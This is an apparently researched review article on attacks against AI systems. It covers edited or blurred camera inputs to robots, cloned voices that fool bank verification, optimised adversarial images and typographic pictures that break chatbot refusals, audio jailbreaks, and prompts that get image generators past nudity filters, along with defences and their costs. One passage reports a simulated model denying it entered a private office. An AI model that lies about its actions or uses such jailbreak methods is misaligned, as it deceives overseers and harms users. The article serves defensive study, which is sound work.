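Attackers can manipulate a robot without breaking into its software by blurring its view, which a smudge on the lens might do, or by holding printed instructions in front of it. Arab 48 reports that the same is true of edited images, but to use those, a real attacker would need access to the video between the cameras and the model, which RoboCurve's researchers controlled.

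Many robots pass camera images, plans and motor commands between programs through shared software called middleware. *SoK: Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots* (2026) reviews research that found flaws in SROS2, the security layer of one widely used system. These flaws let an attacker bypass access controls and publish messages to parts of the robot that should not accept them. An attacker who can publish false camera frames could in principle reproduce RoboCurve's edited condition, but with three cameras, the attacker would have to forge three consistent views and update them after every movement.

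The same survey describes how sound aimed at a robot's camera can disturb the hardware that stabilises its picture, corrupting the images an object detector receives. An attacker may therefore not need to touch the robot to degrade its vision, and in RoboSpoof degraded images were almost as dangerous as false ones.

### Failures of perception and failures of alignment

The remedy depends on whether a deceived model failed to recognize the danger or recognized it and went ahead. A true image usually contains the information the model needed to recognize the danger. If a robot makes someone a drink from a bottle clearly marked as bleach, it either missed the label or ignored it. Better refusal training might fix the problem if the robot ignored the label.

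The case for calling the model's compliance an alignment failure is weak when the images are edited. The edited image showed an apple, and the instruction was to stab it. A person operating the arms from the same screens would probably have done the same, and a kitchen robot needs to be able to cut apples. More refusal training seems unlikely to help, because nothing in the image calls for a refusal. This makes Gemini's nine refusals interesting, but whether it detected the edits or was just more likely to refuse can't be determined from the counts alone.

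The blurred images are the hard case. A blurred image gives too little information about what is on the table, but none of it is false. A careful person who couldn't see what was under the knife would stop and look, so on this view the models showed poor judgement by acting when they didn't know enough. It would also help to know how often they carry out harmless orders with the same blurred images, because a robot that stopped whenever its lens got dirty would do perfectly on RoboCurve's five tasks but might never finish ordinary chores.

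Some experiments with no attacker suggest that a good part of the problem comes from perception. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first described in text and then simulated, with the model controlling a robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but when they controlled the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

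Some failures in the simulations were dishonesty by any ordinary standard, rather than errors of vision. In 62 of 100 simulations, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to bring out failures, so the counts do not estimate how often these failures would happen in a home. They do show that a model's good behaviour in a text conversation is poor evidence of how it will behave when it controls a body.

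### Cloned voices and speaker verification

A cloned voice is a false input of the same kind, but generated from scratch. Banks and government agencies have used speaker verification, which checks whether a caller is the person they claim to be. The system turns a recording of the customer into a vector v₀, the voiceprint, and each new call into a vector v. It accepts the caller if the similarity of v and v₀ is above a threshold. A voice-cloning model is designed to produce speech that sounds like a particular person, so the vector for a good clone tends to be close to v₀. The verifier may be working as designed when it accepts a clone, because it measures only how similar two voices are, not whether a person is speaking.

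In *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* (2023), the technology journalist Joseph Cox describes using a clone of his voice, made with a service from ElevenLabs, to get into his account at Lloyds Bank in Britain. After some failed attempts, the bank's automated phone system accepted the clone and gave him access to his balance and recent transactions. Cox knew his date of birth, which the system also asked for, and had plenty of recordings of himself. A stranger would need to find both, which is harder, although a customer's podcast would provide the recordings.

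The usual defence is a second model that judges whether speech is genuine or synthetic. ASVspoof, a series of public competitions, tests these detectors. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth edition, which used many more speakers and a wider range of recording conditions than earlier ones, and included adversarial attacks for the first time. Researchers often score detectors by equal error rate, which is the share of fakes a detector accepts when its threshold is set so that it rejects the same share of genuine recordings.

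The stronger of the two baseline detectors had an equal error rate of about 29%. The best entry that used only the competition's training data reached about 8.6%, and the best entry allowed to use outside data and models trained on such data reached about 2.6%.

Even a 2.6% error rate would cause problems for a bank. Suppose 100,000 people call in a day and ten of them use cloned voices. The detector would probably catch nine or ten of the clones, but it would also flag about 2,600 real customers, so fewer than one alert in 250 would be correct. Staff who handle that many false alerts soon learn to approve flagged callers without careful checks. The bank could raise the threshold to flag fewer customers, but the detector would then miss more cloned voices.

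Detectors also do worse on material that differs from what they were tested on. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) collected fakes that had circulated on social media and other sites in 2024 and ran open-source detectors on them. The audio detectors' area under the curve, a standard measure of accuracy, was 48% lower than on earlier benchmarks. Detectors that the researchers retrained on the new material did better, but still not as well as human forensic analysts. A bank can reasonably ask for more proof of identity when a detector flags a possible fake, but it shouldn't accept the lack of a flag as proof.

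### Liveness and injection checks

Since a good fake may contain no reliable trace of how it was made, another approach is to check how it reached the system. In a presentation attack, the attacker puts the fake in front of the sensor, for example by playing a cloned voice to a microphone or holding a photograph up to a camera. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the sensor and feeds the fake directly into the software. RoboCurve's edited video was an injection attack, but an attacker could get much the same result with a presentation attack by sticking a lemonade label on a real bottle of bleach.

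Liveness checks address the first route by looking for signs of a living person. The user may have to turn their head or say a newly chosen phrase, which a photograph or an old recording can't do. Injection detection addresses the second route by looking for signs that the data did not come from a real sensor, such as a program that imitates a webcam. Each check can miss attacks that the other catches. A real-time deepfake may turn its head on request, and if someone displays it on a screen in front of a real camera, injection detection won't catch it because nothing was injected.

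*RoboFake* (2026) describes a humanoid robot, with a face shaped and coloured to resemble a real person, that could defeat both liveness checks and deepfake detectors. It moves and reacts, so liveness checks based on motion or responses may not stop it. The camera films a real object, so the light and shadows are right and there are none of the editing traces that deepfake detectors often look for. So far this is mainly a warning about future robots, since the paper also discusses testing detectors on robot faces that are clearly not human. A detector may flag such a face only because it looks artificial, and it will lose that clue as the faces improve.

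Voice cloning poses a more basic problem for banks, because a phone call reaches them as sound and they usually don't control the caller's device. A bank can ask the caller to approve the transaction in an app on a registered phone, which works however good the clone is. A thief can still get through by also stealing the phone or by persuading the customer to approve the transaction.

### Signed images and a second sensor

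A robot's owner controls its sensors, so stronger checks are possible. A camera can hold a secret key and use it to digitally sign each frame's pixels and time stamp. The robot's controller verifies the signature before passing the image to the model. If an attacker edits the image in transit to replace the doll with an apple, the signature no longer matches. The time stamp lets the controller reject old frames that an attacker replays.

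Signing would have blocked RoboCurve's edited images if the attacker had no access to the key and the model accepted only signed images. It doesn't protect against a dirty lens or a false label, because the camera signs whatever it captures. A camera can also sign an image it shouldn't, even when the cryptography is sound. In 2025 Nikon suspended a service that certified photographs as authentic and revoked its certificates, after a photographer found that a camera's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on a picture the camera hadn't taken.

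A robot can also compare readings from different sensors. A depth camera might register the shape of a doll where the colour image shows an apple, and a bottle of bleach may not weigh the same as the drink on its forged label. This makes an attack harder but not impossible, because the other sensors have their own weaknesses. *From bits to atoms* (2026) reviews attacks on GPS and on LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, and cites work by Cao and colleagues in which false LiDAR signals changed a vehicle's driving decisions. Using several sensors helps most when a single attack can't fool them all.

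Blurring needs a different, simpler response. Ordinary software can measure how sharp an image is without knowing what it shows, so a controller could stop the arms whenever sharpness falls below a set level. RoboCurve's researchers want robots to stop when they lack information, even if the user insists that they continue. Google claims that its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model can spot hazards, refuse dangerous instructions and ask a person for help. But a model that uses cameras to spot hazards is still vulnerable to anyone who can edit the camera images.

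### Limits that do not depend on the image

The remaining defence is to restrict what the robot can physically do, regardless of the model's output. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* is pessimistic about this, because engineers could plan for every movement of older robots, which ran fixed programs, but a robot that invents its plan on the spot has no fixed set of movements to restrict. That is a good argument against listing every dangerous plan, but it is less persuasive against limits on speed, force or access to tools, which apply to all plans.

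RoboCurve's tasks show what such limits might prevent. Makers of industrial robots that work beside people already cap speed and contact force, and a separate controller can enforce the cap independently of the model. The cap would soften a blow from an empty hand, but a sharp knife can injure with very little force, so the stabbing task would need a lock that keeps blades out of the gripper until a person releases them. For the socket and the toaster, a residual-current device, the safety switch found in many household fuse boxes, cuts the power when current leaks, even if the model has misidentified the object.

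These are engineering arguments, not results from trials like RoboCurve's, and they don't cover every case. Pouring bleach takes the same movement and about the same force as pouring lemonade, so no limit on the arm's movement or force will prevent one while allowing the other. The owner would have to lock the chemicals away or have the robot wait until a person has looked at the actual bottle.

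## Images and sounds that break a model's refusals

A chatbot that accepts pictures can write almost anything, whereas a classifier can only output a label. An attacker who controls the picture can therefore try to get answers that the developer trained the chatbot to refuse. In 2023, two groups independently found that the old attack on classifiers needed hardly any changes to do this.

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) attacked three small open chatbots, one of them in two versions, and succeeded every time. They started from an image of random noise instead of a photograph and used projected gradient descent, the many-step attack on classifiers, to make the chatbot more likely to begin its answer with a chosen toxic phrase. They needed to control only the beginning, because a model that started with toxic text continued that way.

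A perfect score is less alarming than it sounds, because any answer containing the chosen word counted as toxic. In a related experiment with text attacks, one chatbot swore at the user and then said it was kidding, and this still counted. But some of the answers to images were clearly jailbreaks. One model had refused to explain how to get away with murder, but gave advice when the question came with the image. The advice was poor, which Carlini and colleagues attributed to the model's limited ability.

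In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Henderson and colleagues tested whether a single image could weaken a model's refusals in general. They optimised the image only to make the chatbot MiniGPT-4 more likely to produce a small set of derogatory sentences. They then paired it with 40 harmful instructions, many on other subjects, and reviewed the answers manually. The table shows how often the model complied.

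| Type of request | Ordinary picture | Optimised image | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

MiniGPT-4 already obeyed half of the requests about violence and crime when given an ordinary picture, so its refusals were weak to begin with. Qi and colleagues got a more convincing result with a version of the chatbot LLaVA built on Llama 2 Chat, which had much stronger safety training. Their attack raised the share of toxic answers from 9.2% to 52.3% on prompts chosen to draw out toxic text.

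### Why pixels are easier to search than words

An attack that follows the gradient makes small changes that each help a little. This works on images because a pixel's value can go up by one step in 256 while everything else stays the same. There is no word a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so a text attack has to swap whole words or pieces of words, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which swap will help. Qi and colleagues' text attack, in the last column of the table, took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack and did worse in every category.

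An attacker also has more possible pictures to choose from than texts. MiniGPT-4 turns a 224 × 224 pixel picture into 32 vectors, which take up as much of its input as 32 tokens (words or parts of words). Qi and colleagues calculated that there are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ such pictures, but at most 10¹²⁸ texts of 32 tokens with a vocabulary of 10,000.

Carlini and colleagues tested two of the best text attacks of the time on problems that brute force had already solved, and the better one found a solution in only about 11% of cases. When such attacks fail against a model, that doesn't show the model is robust to text attacks. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would jailbreak models through text alone, and Zou and colleagues published such a search the same year.

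The other weakness is in how the models learned to refuse. MiniGPT-4 uses the text-only chatbot Vicuna, unchanged, as its language model, and Vicuna learned its refusals from typed conversations. Those conversations did not prepare it for images, which the projector converts into vectors that need not match any words.

### Images that work on one model and fail on the next

An outsider who attacks a commercial chatbot has to optimise the image on an open model and hope that it transfers to the chatbot. There were good reasons to expect that it would, because attacks on classifiers transfer, and text strings that Zou and colleagues optimised on open models jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

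Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tried to transfer image jailbreaks between more than 40 open models and mostly failed. Every image jailbroke the model they had optimised it on, whether or not that model had been through safety training. Hardly any worked on another model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. They then optimised single images against eight models at once, and each image jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group.

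Schaeffer and colleagues found transfer only between nearly identical models. Four of the models had the same components and starting values, and differed only in some extra training data. An image optimised on the first raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first. Further training on the same data also weakened the effect. When the attacked model had gone through its data three times instead of once, the score fell to about 40%, not far above the 30% it had with no attack. Transfer became strong only when they attacked eight close relatives of the target together, and an outsider is unlikely to have that many for a commercial model. They stress that their failure to find transferable images does not prove that there are none.

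Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. Suppose a model turns an input x into an internal representation φ(x), a vector of H numbers, and outputs

f(x) = w · φ(x).

A second model computes the same function, but its representation is rotated: it uses Q⁻¹φ(x) in place of φ(x) and Qᵀw in place of w, and the two rotations cancel. Any change to x then affects both outputs equally, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly. Now add a vector δ directly to the representation. The first output shifts by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ. For the most damaging δ of a given length, the second shift divided by the first is

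R = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. If Q is a random rotation, R is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average size is about √(2/(πH)). With H = 4,096, a common width for language models, the second model feels about 1.2% of the effect, and half the time in the wrong direction.

On this account, all language models take words as input, but each system converts pictures into vectors in its own way. Some of the experiments fit this explanation. Text that Gupta and colleagues optimised on two vision-language models had success rates from 0% to 100% on others, while vectors that they optimised for one language model mostly did nothing when fed directly into another.

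But the account doesn't explain why systems should respond more similarly to strange text than to strange pictures. Pixels are a shared input just as words are, and by the same algebra, two systems that responded identically to every picture would share every image jailbreak. Since image jailbreaks don't transfer, the systems must respond differently to strange pictures.

Two newer papers, however, report some transfer. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, optimised one image on a small open model and tested it on five others. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, average success was 52%, compared with 6% for plain requests. Their attack also rewords the requests, which accounts for part of the gain. On four of the five models, the new wording alone succeeded 25% of the time, and adding the image raised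 this to 58%. The gain was smaller on three commercial models, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, where success rose from 20% to 32% on a set that left out the most harmful requests.

*Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports average transfer rates across four sets of requests of 17.0% to GPT-4o, 29.6% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. The rate for Gemini ranged from 11.4% to 58.7% depending on the set. All the commercial models in both papers are small or old, so neither paper shows that a current flagship model is vulnerable.

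Cui and colleagues also noticed that their transferable images contained shapes resembling letters. They suggest that these shapes work on many models because most have learned to read text in pictures. If so, the optimisation may have partly reproduced a much simpler attack, which is to write the request in the picture.

### Pictures that carry the request

The simpler attack needs neither gradients nor access to the model's weights. The user puts some or all of a forbidden request into a picture, as writing or as a scene, and types something harmless beside it. A model that learned its refusals from text can refuse only if it works out the request from the picture and recognises that it should refuse. The harmful meaning may appear only when the model combines the picture and the text, and by then the model may be well into a seemingly routine task, such as describing a picture or filling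 in a missing piece.

Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in pieces*, combined this idea with image optimisation. They made pictures that look harmless to a person but that a vision encoder represents much as it represents forbidden content. The language model therefore receives the forbidden half of the request from the picture. The attack needs access only to the encoder, which is often public. Shayegani and colleagues report high success on several models and argue that alignment training has to cover every kind of input.

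### What an attack image adds to a plain request

An attack's success rate alone doesn't show how much the image contributed. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* by keeping the harmful request fixed and changing the image. They used 313 requests from the public benchmark StrongREJECT, with five models and four published families of attack image, and had another model judge the answers.

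On GPT-4o, the typed request succeeded 1.3% of the time on its own and never with an unrelated, harmless picture. With an attack image that scatters the request among distracting pictures, success rose to 28.4%. The other models showed the same pattern, with one exception. Whether a picture weakens refusals therefore depends on its content or construction, not merely its presence.

No attack worked well on every model. Disguising writing inside the picture worked on more than 80% of requests to GPT-4o but on at most 2% of those to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scattered request worked 28% of the time on GPT-4o and 32% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Plain writing in a picture hardly ever worked on either model, but it worked 73% of the time on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, a small open model.

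Chen and colleagues tried to detect attack images by looking for unusually busy pictures. They measured the variety of the pixel values and the size of the file after JPEG compression, but neither measure reliably separated the pieces of an attack image from ordinary photographs of the same size.

The researchers also tried to find out which property of the image makes the attack work. This was difficult because changing one property usually changes several others. On Gemma 3 4B, for example, two versions of the same attack that differed in padding and borders had success rates 19 points apart.

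The researchers isolated the effect of only one property, whether the scenes in an image matched the subject of the request, and only on one model. Their test images surrounded each request with generated scenes on the same subject. When they shuffled the scenes so that each request appeared with scenes made for another, the attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B fell by about 12 points, although the number of pictures and both measures of busyness stayed the same. The other four models showed no significant effect.

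Even on Qwen, relevance to the request may not be what mattered. The shuffled scenes came from other harmful requests, so a second harmful subject may have made the model more cautious. A comparison with harmless scenes would settle this, but Chen and colleagues had not yet run it. The results are also uncertain because their automated judge agreed with human labels only 80% of the time.

### Why another study found no advantage for images

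*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Twenty-six experienced red-teamers, people who attack systems to test them, wrote 363 scenarios, each in two versions, one with a picture and one with text alone. Native speakers rated the answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni without knowing which model had written them. In English, the attacks succeeded 26.7% of the time with images and 28.8% with text alone. Only Pixtral Large showed a clear difference, with attacks succeeding 45.5% of the time with images and 55.4% with text alone.

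The choice of models can't explain the disagreement. Van Doren and Ford had earlier run the same scenarios on GPT-4o and got 30.1% with text alone and 8.4% with images. Chen and colleagues found the reverse order on a model of the same name, with 1.3% for text alone and 28.4% with images.

The two comparisons used different text, images and criteria for success. Ford and colleagues' text versions already used jailbreak devices such as role-play, whereas Chen and colleagues' text was a bare request that most models refuse. In 211 of the 363 scenarios, Ford and colleagues' red-teamers paired harmful text with a harmless image, and Chen and colleagues recorded no successes on GPT-4o in a similar condition. Only 89 scenarios had text inside the picture, and 63 had a harmful picture with an innocent or ambiguous caption. Ford and colleagues also used a looser standard for success, counting any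 rating of "mildly harmful" or above, while Chen and colleagues' judge had to find the answer reasonably specific and convincing.

The two results are compatible. An image designed for the attack can greatly help a request that would otherwise fail, but pictures add little, on average, to text attacks that skilled people have already made effective. A developer who ran only Ford and colleagues' scenarios could easily conclude that images need no special attention.

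Ford and colleagues also ran the scenarios in Mexican Spanish, where attacks succeeded 22.6% of the time with images and 23.1% without. Role-play was much less effective than in English, but harmful pictures were more effective. The success rate against Pixtral Large fell from 50.5% in English to 32.0% in Spanish, while the rate against Qwen Omni rose from 31.2% to 35.6%, making Qwen the most vulnerable of the four models.

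Ford and colleagues attribute this to refusal training based on English. That fits the change in ranking better than it fits the drop in role-play's effectiveness, since a model with less practice at refusing in Spanish should be easier to trick in Spanish. They acknowledge that the translated prompts may have been less persuasive, but this would not explain why harmful pictures became more effective.

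They also report that the attack success rate against OpenAI's models fell from 19.2% for older models to 14.7% for the newer one, but the first figure is for English only and the second averages English and Spanish. In English alone, the newer model's rate was 18.1%.

### Spoken requests and altered recordings

Both kinds of attack can also use sound. Carlini and Wagner had already used gradients to control a speech recognition model's transcriptions, and Qi and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that the same kind of attack would work on language models that accept audio. A user can also speak a request aloud to test whether refusals learned from text apply to speech.

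Yang and colleagues reported in 2024 that attacks succeeded on roughly 70% of harmful queries in audio form, which suggests that models often fail to refuse spoken requests. To find out how much the sound itself contributes, a tester would put each query to the same model twice, once typed and once spoken, much as Chen and colleagues did with and without a picture. The voice would account for nearly all of the 70% if the model answered only 2% of the typed queries, but for little of it if the model answered 60%.

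Speech also carries information that typed text lacks, such as tone and accent. Ford and colleagues cite *StyleBreak*, a 2026 paper on audio jailbreaks that exploit style. A developer could remove this information by transcribing the speech and giving the model only the transcript, so that refusals learned from text apply directly. But the assistant could then no longer detect a worried voice or a smoke alarm, and detecting such sounds is part of the reason for building a model that accepts audio. Attackers could also target the transcriber.

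### What a jailbroken model can still do

A jailbreak does less harm if the answers it gets are wrong. Many jailbreaks disguise the request in long text, and earlier researchers had found that this makes the model perform worse, a loss they called the jailbreak tax. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured this tax on five of the company's Claude models, using 28 jailbreaks and five sets of multiple-choice science questions. All the jailbreaks were text-only.

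Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, lost 33.1% of its score on average when jailbroken. Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking setting, lost 7.7%. If both had scored 60 without a jailbreak, Haiku would have dropped to about 40 and Opus to about 55. Stronger models decode disguised requests more easily, which leaves them more capacity for answering.

The loss also depended on the task, averaging 21.8% across the models on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly tested recall of biology. In a preliminary experiment in which a version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, the average loss was 40%, so performance on long tasks may still drop sharply. But the trend gives less reason to hope that jailbroken answers will be useless. Stronger models may also lose less performance under picture jailbreaks, since they are probably better at reading a request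 scattered across an image, though Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

### Cleaning the picture, or training on it

The defences developed for classifiers don't work as well for chatbots. Qi and colleagues consider adversarial training too expensive at the scale of a language model, and most certified defences assume a fixed list of labels. Both also assume that the attacker makes only small changes to the input, but a user attacking a chatbot in their own chat window doesn't need to hide the changes and can upload an image that looks like static.

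Cleaning the picture is more practical. DiffPure adds noise to drown out the attack pattern, then uses a diffusion model to restore a natural-looking picture. When Qi and colleagues used it to clean images before passing them to MiniGPT-4, the share of toxic answers to their unrestricted attack image fell from 66.0% to between 31% and 34%, about the same as with an ordinary picture. It worked less well against a fainter attack image, where the share fell from 53.6% to between 37.5% and 49.8%, depending on how much noise they added.

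Qi and colleagues warn that an adaptive attack might still work after a picture is cleaned, and Athalye and colleagues broke several defences that clean pictures before classifying them. Cleaning also does little to stop a request written in the picture, because a good restoration keeps the words legible.

Developers can instead extend refusal training to pictures. VLGuard, by Zong and colleagues (2024), does this by further training a vision-language model on a filtered safety dataset. The paper's title describes this as safety "at (almost) no cost", which is plausible for the computation, since fine-tuning takes little computation compared with the original training. False refusals are harder to control. If nearly all the training pictures of kitchen knives are paired with harmful requests, the model may learn to refuse a question about sharpening one. The data therefore needs plenty of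 harmless requests about the same kinds of picture.

Such training also can't be expected to cover types of attack that are missing from its data. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the disguised writing but answered about a third of the scattered requests. AdaShield takes less compute because it adds a safety warning to the prompt instead of changing the model's weights, but it relies on the model to apply the warning to whatever it finds in the picture.

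### Classifiers around the model, and their costs

A safety classifier doesn't depend on the main model's judgement. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations against a written set of rules, the "constitution". The version that Zhu and colleagues tested examines the whole exchange, including the answer. This should help against attacks that use images or sound, because a forbidden answer in plain text looks the same whether the request arrived as text, an image or speech. It helps less if the attacker also gets the model to disguise its answer. Image generators need a different kind of filter, since their output is a picture.

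Zhu and colleagues tested their jailbreaks against the deployed biology classifier with 25 forbidden prompts. Many of the jailbreaks rarely got past it. Some elaborate disguises got past on 52% to 92% of prompts but reduced the model's ability by about a third. An attack produced by automated search, however, got past on 92% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model, and reduced ability by less than 5%. The closest alternative got past on 84% of prompts with two of the models but reduced their ability by 10% to 14%. Since a single prompt moves the success rate by four points, the difference in lost ability is clearer than the difference in success rate. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making a frontier model meaningfully less capable.

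A classifier mainly burdens people who aren't attacking anything. If it wrongly blocks one harmless exchange in a thousand, a service that handles ten million exchanges a day blocks about 10,000 of them. Biology students and nurses are likely to be refused more often than most users, because their ordinary questions are closest to the forbidden ones. Limiting the rules to a narrow subject reduces the problem, but leaves the model's own refusals to prevent other kinds of harm.

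The classifier also needs computing power for every exchange it reads. Suppose a thorough classifier uses 20% as much computing power as the main model, and a crude one uses 1%. If the crude classifier reads everything and sends the most suspicious 5% to the thorough one, the total is 2% instead of 20%. But an attack then has to fool only the crude classifier, because the thorough one checks only what the crude one sends it.

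## Getting forbidden pictures out of image generators

Developers who want an image generator to refuse nudity or gore have to block these pictures even when the request contains no forbidden words. Much of the difficulty comes from how the generator turns words into pictures.

### From a prompt to a picture

Most publicly available generators are diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by repairing damaged ones. During training, the developer takes a captioned picture x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

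xₜ = √aₜ x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) ε.

The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases, so the picture is almost intact at the first step and almost pure noise at the last. The network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the caption, which a text encoder has turned into vectors c. It then has to predict the noise. If n is its prediction, training reduces the average of

‖ε − n(xₜ, t, c)‖².

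To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes part of the predicted noise at each step. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the picture and expand it at the end. The prompt alone tends to have too weak an effect, so the generator usually makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them:

g = n(xₜ, t) + w [n(xₜ, t, c) − n(xₜ, t)].

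Suppose the network predicts noise of 0.30 at one point in the picture without the prompt and 0.34 with it. If the guidance strength w is 7.5, the generator uses 0.30 + 7.5 × 0.04, or 0.60.

By this stage the generator works with vectors instead of words. "A cat asleep on a sofa" and "a tabby dozing on the couch" share few words, but the text encoder gives them similar vectors, so the generator produces similar pictures. In the same way, an indirect description of a forbidden scene can produce much the same picture as an explicit one.

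### Training data, prompts, weights and finished pictures

Developers can intervene at four points. They can choose the training pictures, check the prompt, alter the trained weights, or check the finished picture.

Removing forbidden pictures from the training data keeps a generator from copying them, but it may still produce similar ones by combining things it learned separately, which is how it can draw an astronaut on a horse. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* therefore examines a stricter policy of removing every picture of a child. For ethical and legal reasons, the researchers used children wearing glasses as a stand-in for abuse material. The best detection method they considered found 94% of the children, which would leave six million pictures in a dataset that contained 100 million pictures of children. Anyone who has the model's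 weights can also train it further on new pictures. The policy also limits honest users, who couldn't use the generator to draw children for a school leaflet.

Prompt filters block requests before the generator runs. A list of banned words is easy to avoid because a paraphrase can produce the same picture. A language model that checks the whole prompt does better, but it still has to predict what picture will result. In June 2026 the British security company Mindgard showed the BBC that ChatGPT would produce gory and sexualised images from a prompt that didn't specify their subject. MyJoyOnline's republication of the BBC story, *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, reports that OpenAI added safeguards against the prompt, but small changes to it still produced disturbing pictures. A month later Mindgard found that the jailbreak also worked on Grok,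 the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026).

Concept erasure changes the weights so that the model no longer draws a particular thing. In one well-known method, by Gandikota and colleagues, the developer retrains the network so that its prediction for the unwanted concept c becomes

n(xₜ, t) − s [n(xₜ, t, c) − n(xₜ, t)],

where both predictions on the right come from the original network and s sets the strength. In the example above, with s = 1, the network would learn to answer 0.26 instead of 0.34. The prompt now pushes the picture away from the concept.

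This retraining changes the response to particular inputs, usually the concept's name and similar phrases, so other inputs may still draw out what the network learned about the concept. Researchers at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering tested this on models from which others had erased artists' styles. The models no longer produced a style when the prompt named the artist, but they did when the researchers replaced the name with an artificial input computed for the purpose.

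Output classifiers look at the finished picture, so the wording of the request can't mislead them. But many pictures are borderline, which makes them hard to classify. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) compared several classifiers with human judgements of pictures that commercial generators had returned. NudeNet, a popular nudity detector, caught 8% of the explicit pictures from OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and 24% of those from its GPT-Image-2. Another model, InternVL2, caught 95% of the explicit pictures from GPT-Image-2, but two thirds of the pictures it flagged were not explicit. Each picture had already got past the company's own filters, so these were hard cases, and both classifiers would probably do better on everything that users request.

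A stricter moderation threshold can help a great deal. Kharlapenko and colleagues put OpenAI's moderation classifier around an open generator and varied only the classifier's threshold. Two earlier automated attacks succeeded on 13.0% and 8.3% of images at the lenient setting, but on none at the strict one. The researchers' own attack still succeeded on roughly 3% of prompts at the strict setting. A strict threshold also blocks more swimwear adverts and medical drawings, so companies don't simply choose the strictest one.

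### White Circle's test of nudity filters

Kharlapenko and colleagues work for White Circle, an AI security company. Their system automatically writes text prompts, sends them to a generator through its public interface and scores the pictures that come back, so it needs no access to the generator's weights. The model that writes the prompts is free to download, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, scores the pictures.

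The main test concerned female nudity, which all the tested services prohibit. Each prompt produced three images, and the attempt counted as a success if at least one broke the nudity rule. An AI judge picked out likely violations, and members of the research team confirmed them. After White Circle released the preprint in September 2026, it also tested the companies' newer models. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*, an entertainment site's summary of a report by Startup Fortune, gives the results of those later tests.

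| Company | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Nano Banana 2: 9.5% | Nano Banana 2.1: 20.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2: 3.3% | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare: 7.8% |

DALL·E 3, a 2023 model, failed 13.3% of the time. Infobae's headline, *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026), attributes that figure to ChatGPT, which makes OpenAI's current product look worse than the test found.

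Both companies' newer models failed more than twice as often as the models they replaced. White Circle has suggested two reasons, according to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or the companies may have put more effort into capability than into safeguards. There is no evidence yet for either explanation. The results of an automated search can also vary between runs, so a single pair of rates isn't enough to determine the size of the change.

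White Circle says it shared its results with some AI companies through mutual contacts. Watson reports that neither OpenAI nor Google initially answered questions from the technology site Ars Technica about the findings.

OpenAI's own test suggests the opposite. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks on the prompt, any uploaded picture and the result, and reports results for a fixed set of prompts that the company wrote to provoke violations. In the sexual category, GPT-Image-2.5-Flare showed the user a forbidden image 1.04% of the time, compared with 2.07% for the earlier system, a difference that OpenAI says isn't statistically significant. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 193 prompts, in which Flare let through two images and its predecessor four.

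A fixed set of prompts tests how well a system handles attacks its developer has already thought of. White Circle's system adapts to each generator and keeps searching until it finds an attack that works, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do. A new model could do better on the fixed prompts but worse against White Circle's system, which may have happened with Flare.

### What the rates leave out

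White Circle counts an attempt as a failure if any of its three images breaks the rule. Nano Banana 2.1's 20.7% failure rate therefore means that between 6.9% and 20.7% of its images broke the rule, depending on whether failed attempts usually produced one bad image or three.

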